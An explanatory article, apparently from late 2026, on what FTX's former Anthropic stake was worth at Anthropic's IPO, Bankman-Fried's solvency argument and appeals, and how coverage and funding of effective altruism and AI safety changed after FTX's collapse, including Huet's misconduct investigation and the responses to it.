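Anthropic first proposed to sell its shares to the public at $70 to $78 each but eventually charged $83. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) also reported a close just above $97.

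Anthropic split its shares in September, replacing each one with ten, so FTX's 44.5 million shares would now be about 445 million. Multiplying the new price of $97.17 by the old count gives only $4.3 billion, a tenth of what the holding would be worth. A split lowers the price of each share but doesn't change the value of the whole holding.

The notice of the split on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026) mentions Class A and Class N ordinary stock, but not the preferred stock that FTX owned. Preferred stock in a start-up normally converts into ordinary stock when the company goes public, on terms that normally adjust for any split. The share counts suggest that FTX's shares were adjusted too. Grigera Naón reported that a price of $78 would value Anthropic at roughly $1.4 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. FTX's 445 million would be 2.5 percent of those. If the split had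 not applied to FTX's shares, its stake would have fallen from 7.84 percent to a quarter of 1 percent in under three years, which is hard to believe even for a company that was constantly raising money.

The shares' lack of voting rights doesn't affect this sum. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before going public, gives the non-voting Class N shares the same economic rights as Class A. Class N shares generally convert to Class A when the owner sells them to an unrelated buyer.

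| Price | Dollars per share, after the split | Value of FTX's former shares ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Alameda's purchase, 2021 | 1.12 | 0.5 |
| The estate's sales, 2024 | 3.00 | 1.34 |
| Bottom of the proposed range | 70 | 31.2 |
| Top of the proposed range | 78 | 34.7 |
| Price in the public offering | 83 | 37.0 |
| First day's close | 97.17 | 43.3 |

Any 2024 buyers who kept their shares had therefore made about 32 times their money by the first day's close. ATIC's $500 million would have become $16.2 billion, and Jane Street's $100 million about $3.2 billion.

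Much larger estimates have been published. In October, EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) multiplied 7.84 percent by a possible company value of $1.5 trillion. The article noted that this was "before later dilution", but dilution would remove most of that value. When FTX owned 7.84 percent, Anthropic had about 5.7 billion shares, counted as they are now. It has since issued roughly 12 billion more, many of them to investors whose money helped to make it worth over a trillion dollars. FTX's 445 million shares would now be part of a total about three times as large. At a company value of $1.5 trillion, they would be worth about $37 billion.

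Making the same mistake with the first day's closing price gives about $137 billion, and starting from the original 13.56 percent stake gives more than $230 billion.

### Do the gains show that FTX was solvent?

Bankman-Fried says that FTX was solvent, meaning its assets were worth more than its debts, and had merely become illiquid, meaning it could not pay those debts as they fell due. The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026) reports that he argues in his petition to the US Supreme Court that there were "always more than enough assets available to repay customers" and that customers have now been repaid with substantial interest. He also complained to the New York Times in November 2026 about the administrators who sold the Anthropic shares.

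He has a point about the repayments. Few people expected in November 2022 that FTX's customers would recover the full dollar value of their accounts, but the estate's repayment plan gave them that plus interest. His case looks even stronger at today's prices, since the Anthropic shares alone would cover the $8 billion shortfall more than five times.

In November 2022, the shares were worth far less than $43 billion. FTX's own balance sheet listed them at $500 million, a sixteenth of the shortfall. The estate received $1.34 billion for them in 2024, a small part of the $14.7 billion to $16.5 billion it expected to distribute. Most of that money came from other assets, including crypto that had recovered from its 2022 lows.

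FTX could not have used the shares to cover withdrawals during the run. Customers wanted their money within days, but Anthropic was a private company, and the estate took a year and a half to sell the shares. It abandoned one attempt and needed a court's approval. If Bankman-Fried had found a buyer that week, he would have sold at something like the 2022 price, and FTX would have missed the later gains. To collect $43 billion, he would have had to keep the shares for four more years while customers went without their deposits.

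The repayments also look more generous in dollars than in crypto. Bankruptcy law fixes a claim at its value on the day of filing, and FTX filed near the bottom of the market. The estate valued a bitcoin at about $16,900, but in September 2026 one cost about $77,000. A customer who had left one bitcoin at FTX got back its dollar value at filing, with interest, which was not enough to buy another. Bankman-Fried's argument values FTX's assets at later prices but its debts at November 2022 prices.

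This correction alone does not refute his argument. If FTX had owed the entire $8 billion shortfall in bitcoin, the debt would have grown to about $36.5 billion by September 2026, still less than the Anthropic shares were worth two months later. Many customers held dollars or stablecoins, so the real debt would have grown less. If the only question were whether someone who kept everything until late 2026 could have paid everyone back, the answer might well be yes.

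Nobody knew in 2021 that Anthropic would succeed. Alameda put customers' money into a company with 40 employees and no product. The customers would bear the loss if Anthropic failed, but FTX's owners would keep the profit if it succeeded, because depositors are owed only their deposits. The customers had not agreed to the bet and did not know about it. A good result does not make up for that, especially when the bet was one of many and people remember it because it succeeded.

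Huxiu speculates that if Bankman-Fried had lasted a few more years, he could have sold the shares, covered FTX's shortfall and stayed on magazine covers as a genius and philanthropist. That seems possible, but he would still have committed fraud, even if he got away with it.

His complaint about the administrators is weaker still. They were working under court supervision for people who had been waiting for their money since 2022, and keeping the shares would have meant betting the creditors' money again. Selling brought a substantial profit on a risky holding. The buyers who paid $30 a share in 2024 were professional investors, and presumably few of them expected to multiply their money by 32.

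### What the courts decided

The Anthropic stake was already an issue at the trial in autumn 2023, when Anthropic's value was rising quickly. Huxiu reports that the defence hoped to use the investment as evidence of Bankman-Fried's business judgement. Before the defence could do so, prosecutors wrote to ask Judge Kaplan to exclude evidence of Anthropic's value. Kaplan did not let the defence argue to the jury that FTX had enough assets to make its customers whole. At the sentencing, he compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who gambles stolen money in Las Vegas, wins, and expects a lighter sentence for paying it back.

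On 12 June 2026, a three-judge panel of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction and an order to forfeit $11 billion. The panel found his claim that he could have repaid customers did not matter given the "robust" evidence of his part in the fraud, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*.

The judges relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision. A painting contractor had won public work in Pennsylvania by lying about its use of a disadvantaged supplier. It did the painting and argued that the state had lost nothing. The Court held that someone who obtains money by lying about something important can be guilty of wire fraud without meaning to leave the victim poorer. FTX's customers sent their money because the company told them it would keep their deposits safe, so on this theory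 the crime did not depend on whether they eventually got the money back.

Bankman-Fried petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 September 2026. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* sets out his two questions: whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in this kind of fraud trial, and whether the forfeiture is unconstitutional.

Bankman-Fried's complaint about fairness is stronger than the solvency argument behind it. He argues that if losses are irrelevant, the judge should not have let prosecutors suggest that customers had lost billions while stopping him from answering. That complaint could in principle win him a new trial without showing that he was innocent. But the jury reached its verdict before the estate had sold any Anthropic shares or repaid customers, so the defence could have offered only a forecast of repayment, however accurate it turned out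 to be.

Bankman-Fried's $11.02 billion forfeiture is a personal debt to the government, separate from the money customers received. He calls it an excessive fine under the Eighth Amendment. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) reported his argument that he had already given up assets so that customers could be repaid, and that a fine this large could leave him unable to support himself after prison. The government's response was due on 16 November, and The Block expected the Supreme Court to act on the petition before the end of the year.

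## How did coverage of effective altruism and AI safety change after the collapse?

In April 2022, Bloomberg Businessweek presented effective altruism as the young billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's plan for his money. In March 2023, the magazine published an investigation, centred on AI risk, into how people in and around the movement treated one another. The reporter, Ellen Huet, mentioned Bankman-Fried mainly as a donor.

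### Huet's investigation

Huet wrote about three overlapping groups in the San Francisco Bay Area: effective altruists, AI safety researchers and rationalists, who try to correct errors in their own thinking. Many rationalists gathered around two Berkeley nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning skills. Huet argued that people who believe they are preventing human extinction can come to see misconduct as minor by comparison. The risk is greater where friends, housemates, employers and funders all belong to the same circle.

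Eight women told her in interviews that sexual harassment and abuse were common in these groups, though their accounts remain allegations. Five alleged that men in the community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them, and some of the five spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. One said that she lost job offers and speaking invitations after confronting a prominent AI researcher, and that others told her such allegations held back AI safety. Rochelle Shen, a startup founder who used to run a group house, recalled a mediator telling her to "think about the consequences for the community" when she was dealing with an allegation against a man.

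The best-documented case concerned CFAR. In 2018 two people accused a man who had worked and volunteered there of abusing them during relationships with him. A CFAR committee circulated a summary of its investigation into earlier claims. The summary largely cleared him and called him "an important community hub and driver". After an outcry, CFAR apologised for a "terribly inadequate" response, disbanded the committee and banned the man from its events. This case supports Huet's argument better than most of the interviews do, because the committee stated in writing that the man was useful to the cause.

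Former members described the pressure of the beliefs themselves. Qiaochu Yuan left a mathematics doctorate at Berkeley and stopped planning for retirement once he took seriously the idea that AI could wipe out humanity within 20 years. He told Huet that people will do "all sorts of crazy stuff" if someone convinces them it will help prevent the end of the world. Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, had written publicly about spending three weeks of 2017 in hospital with delusions. She partly blamed her job, which sometimes involved imagining how an AI might torture people, though she acknowledged taking psychedelics.

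Huet linked this culture to grant money. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, explained in a blog post why he had become eager to prevent an AI disaster. Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants rose from $2 million in 2015 to more than $100 million in 2021, and MIRI alone received $7.7 million in 2019. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said she had never understood how anyone could tell that their work was making AI safer. According to her, people deferred to high-status members who said AI mattered most.

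Huet wrote that the alleged abuse does not make AI safety less important. She ended with the "paper clip maximizer", an imaginary AI that destroys everything else in its pursuit of paper clips. She thought the people who worried about such a machine had similar tunnel vision.

Huet's figure for Bankman-Fried's own contribution is misleading, though, because most of the money bought shares in Anthropic. She wrote that he had put nearly $600 million into related causes. Fortune (2022) had reported three days after the bankruptcy filing that the FTX Foundation and its sister nonprofits put their donations to all causes at $190 million. Only the Anthropic investment is large enough to explain the remaining $400 million or so. Huet may have added that $500 million investment to some of the grants, or used the $580 million that Anthropic raised in the whole round.

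### What effective altruists and rationalists replied

The most specific complaint was that Huet did not date most of the incidents, several of which were years old, so a reader could easily think they were all recent. Some rationalists also believed that two of her stories concerned the same man, whom several groups had already banned from their events, and they objected that she had left this out. Others answered that the bans had been patchy. One of the accused men had spoken at an online rationalist meetup in 2020, and nobody had objected when the organisers announced it.

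Critics of the article also noticed that where it identified a man, the community had usually turned against him. But that pattern would be likely if women whose complaints had gone badly were the most afraid of retaliation and so asked Huet to leave out identifying details. So the identified cases can't show how the community handled the anonymous ones.

A third argument was about base rates. Some readers said there was no good evidence that abuse was more common among rationalists than elsewhere, and eight interviews cannot show that it is. One reader calculated the effect of having few women. If 1 percent of men harass women, a group of 1,000 people that is 10 percent female has 900 men, so 9 harassers for 100 women. A balanced group of the same size has 5 harassers for 500 women. The first group has nine times as many harassers per woman, even though its men are no more likely to harass.

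That example exaggerates the imbalance in effective altruism. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* cites a 2020 survey that found the movement was 71 percent male. If everyone else is counted as female, there would be about 7 harassers for 290 women, roughly two and a half times the rate in a balanced group. The argument was meant partly to defend the community, but it gives women a reason to be more careful there and organisers a reason to do more about harassment than other groups do.

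Women who worked on AI disagreed about the article. One alignment researcher said she had never experienced anything close to sexual misconduct in the community and thought the article was extremely biased. Another said she had experienced abuse in these circles, found the dismissive replies horrifying and no longer wanted to visit the forum where people posted them.

The article may well have given a distorted picture of how common abuse was. Its narrower claim, that people sometimes weighed a complaint against the importance of the mission, holds up better against the replies because the CFAR case supports it whatever the overall rate of abuse. It is also still unclear who should handle such complaints. In November 2026 Austin Chen, a co-founder of the regranting organisation Manifund, called for an "AI safety court" to judge allegations on behalf of the field's many separate groups and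 events. He was replying to Young (2026), who, in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, wanted some kind of reporting system but worried that it could have a chilling effect.

### Bloomberg from 2022 to 2026

Between Faux's first profile and Huet's investigation, Bloomberg mostly covered effective altruism as part of the story of FTX's money. In December 2022, reporters Sophie Alexander and Laura Davison explained the background to Bankman-Fried's giving in a Bloomberg podcast episode, *SBF's Effective Altruism*, which also covered what might happen to the people and charities he had funded.

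| Date | Writer | How effective altruism appears | What place AI has |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Faux | A plan for giving away a fortune, which the pursuit of money might corrupt | One passing mention |
| November 2022 | Levine | One of the places where customers' money may have gone | Anthropic is a $500 million entry on the balance sheet |
| December 2022 | Alexander and Davison | The background to Bankman-Fried's donations | The introduction names pandemics and climate change |
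| March 2023 | Huet | Part of a closed subculture that could excuse misconduct | The central subject |
| January 2026 | Levine | FTX's "distinctive charitable mission" | The opening is about charity in general |

In the last entry, *FTX Does Some Effective Altruism*, Levine (2026) began under the heading "'The' vs. 'a'" by recalling FTX as a lucrative business that inexperienced young people ran sloppily from luxury apartments. Two days earlier, a Delaware bankruptcy judge had ruled in a dispute that depended on those two words.

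Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former Jane Street trader, joined the FTX Foundation in 2022. His terms, which FTX kept in a shared Google document, included a bonus of at least $1 million, half in cash and half as a donation to a charity of his choice. That September, Bankman-Fried set the charitable half at $650,000 for the first part of the year. jk recounts in *FTX, Dead for 3 Years, Donates $650,000* that FTX went bankrupt before Rheingans-Yoo had named a recipient.

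The court later allowed his claim for the money. He first chose the charitable arm of the prediction-market company Manifold, but he sat on its board and the FTX estate was suing it. He then offered to send the money to 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that supports vaccine trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. The estate's lawyers replied that the court's order covered "the" effective altruist charity, meaning his first choice, so he could not pick another. They also argued that the donation would repeat the fraud's pattern, in which insiders used creditors' money to help their friends and their own reputations.

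Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group* (2026) reported that Judge Karen Owens found no credible basis for the estate's opposition. Sullivan (2026), in *FTX Trust Hit With Sanctions After Ch. 11 Donation Fight Loss*, reported that the estate also faced sanctions over litigation that Owens thought had harmed everyone involved. The estate filed notice of an appeal two days after the hearing. Its lawyers' concern about the first charity was reasonable, but once Rheingans-Yoo had switched to a charity that tests vaccines, their argument rested almost entirely on the word "the" and the charity's link to effective altruism.

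### Did FTX cause the change?

Harsh criticism of effective altruism was already in print when FTX failed. The MIT Technology Review feature, published only weeks earlier, described longtermism as a project that concentrated decisions among a few technocrats. It opened with Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who ran for Congress in Oregon with $11 million in support from a political committee set up by Bankman-Fried. Flynn lost the Democratic primary, and one voter called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, complained that a few funders selected the ideas they liked and that people had to speak their language to get ahead. Hesketh-Rowe told Huet much the same thing five months later. Several incidents in Huet's article predate FTX's founding.

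The timing makes it difficult to separate FTX's effect on coverage from AI's. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after the bankruptcy filing, which gave editors a new reason to cover a group that had been worrying about AI for years. A second wave of attention followed in November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive for five days. Two of the four directors who voted to remove him had ties to effective altruism. Journalists would have asked about the movement's influence on AI companies after that vote even if FTX had never existed.

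After the collapse, the coverage moved toward AI and grew as AI companies became more important. The progress of AI explains the number of later articles better than FTX does. If FTX had been the main cause, the coverage would probably have stayed on fraud and earning to give, and faded after Bankman-Fried's sentencing in March 2024. FTX gave every later article a familiar villain and probably made journalists more suspicious of the movement's claims about itself.

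In June 2023 Ben West, then interim managing director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, reviewed surveys of effective altruists, university students and the general public, and concluded that FTX's collapse had not changed feelings toward effective altruism very much. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2023) disagreed. The same surveys showed that effective altruists' satisfaction with their community had fallen by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale, to about 7.5. Thirty percent of respondents said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures.

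AnonymousEAForumAccount also gathered public data on donations, giving pledges, newsletter subscriptions, web traffic, Google searches and conferences, and found a "broad-based and worrisome deterioration" in the year after the bankruptcy. These data capture departures better than the surveys do, since people who leave a movement tend not to fill in its questionnaires. However, activity could have fallen simply because FTX had stopped funding it. The data also do not measure press coverage, so they cannot show how much of the damage it caused.

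Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, took "a hit from FTX" but has "more than recovered", according to its chief executive, Sjir Hoeijmakers. Gizmodo, citing a Financial Times report, put donations through the organisation at $1.2 billion in 2024 and about $2 billion in 2025. Bad publicity does not seem to have deterred people who work in AI, who are effective altruism's largest new source of donors.

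### Anthropic and FTX in 2026

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic's shares began trading and Netflix released *The Altruists*, a drama series about Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison. Elizabeth Scharpf, an economist who founded a business making affordable menstrual pads in Rwanda, used the coincidence to accuse the technology industry of laundering its reputation. Scharpf (2026) argued in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* that donors use promises of future giving to excuse reckless ways of making money. Her examples were Bankman-Fried's fraud and Anthropic's prospectus, which has more than 90 pages on risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

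Scharpf also accused the movement of taking credit for other people's work. Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee had used randomised trials to find out which anti-poverty programmes worked years before anyone spoke of effective altruism, and they won the 2019 Nobel Prize in economics for it. She is right about the history, but using economists' evidence to choose charities is sensible and has little to do with whether Anthropic's founders are behaving recklessly. The prospectus is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that sells shares has to tell investors about serious risks. The main question is why people who believe those warnings are building the technology, and the FTX collapse doesn't help answer it.

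Conservative commentators have used the connection more aggressively. Strom (2026) wrote in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* that much of Anthropic's early money came through Bankman-Fried, which is true. Strom also called the AI safety community a "clan" whose claims to independence are invented, and pointed out that both Bankman-Fried and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lobbied for regulation of their own industries. Elon Musk, whose companies compete with Anthropic, has endorsed such comparisons.

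In the left-wing magazine Jacobin, Jacob Davis's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argued that the movement now spends most of its money on people like its own members. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made about $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million, or 58 percent, went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, while global health and development got about $150 million. These categories may not match Huet's exactly, but the growth she described has clearly continued.

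Davis also said that AI safety can hardly be neglected when Anthropic went public at about $1.5 trillion. This confuses investment in AI companies with funding for safety research, which effective altruists usually want to separate. Investors were paying for a share of the profits from AI products, and a company can raise any amount for those while research on controlling them remains short of money. His complaint about insularity is stronger. He noted that Manifund had recently caused an uproar by hiring Ellison as an administrator after she served a prison sentence for her part in the FTX fraud.

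The comparison with FTX has some basis. Some of the charities that depended on Bankman-Fried's fortune may soon depend on the fortunes of Anthropic's seven founders, who have all pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, a promise much like his. Young, who wishes he had done better in 2022, suspects the movement may be returning to the "freewheeling" grantmaking of that year.

Using the comparison to accuse Anthropic of fraud, however, is guilt by association. Taking Bankman-Fried's money or sharing some of his philosophy is not evidence that Anthropic has defrauded anyone, and the company kept him off its board. Lobbying for regulation proves little either, since honest and dishonest companies both do it, and a proposed rule should be judged by its effects. The Amodeis have distanced themselves from effective altruism, but they have close connections to it. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's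 president, is married to Karnofsky.

The amounts at stake are far larger than anything Bankman-Fried gave. Before the listing, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* took Forbes's estimate that each founder owned about 1.8 percent of the company and valued the seven pledges at $37.8 billion. That is nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has given away in its whole history. At the first day's closing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion, and the same calculation gives

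0.80 × 0.018 × $1.75 trillion × 7 ≈ $176 billion

This figure is probably too high, because each founder's percentage must have fallen as Anthropic issued new shares after Forbes made its estimate. It also assumes that everyone keeps the pledge. Some effective altruists doubt that they will, because they have seen few people under 40 give away millions after a windfall.

Pirate Wires expects much of the new money to pass through a few organisations, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. Brian Mittendorf, who studies nonprofit accounting at Ohio State University, told the publication that the donors would probably spend the money differently from earlier rich Americans, who often favoured the arts and universities.

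Money from Anthropic's founders creates a conflict of interest for AI safety that FTX's money did not. The researchers Bankman-Fried funded had no role in supervising a crypto exchange. Many likely recipients of the founders' money study the dangers of systems like Anthropic's, and some advise governments on how to regulate them. If their funders hold Anthropic shares, advice that slows the company down could reduce the researchers' future grants. A foundation could weaken that incentive by selling donated shares as soon as it receives them, but the founders would still own the shares they had not donated.
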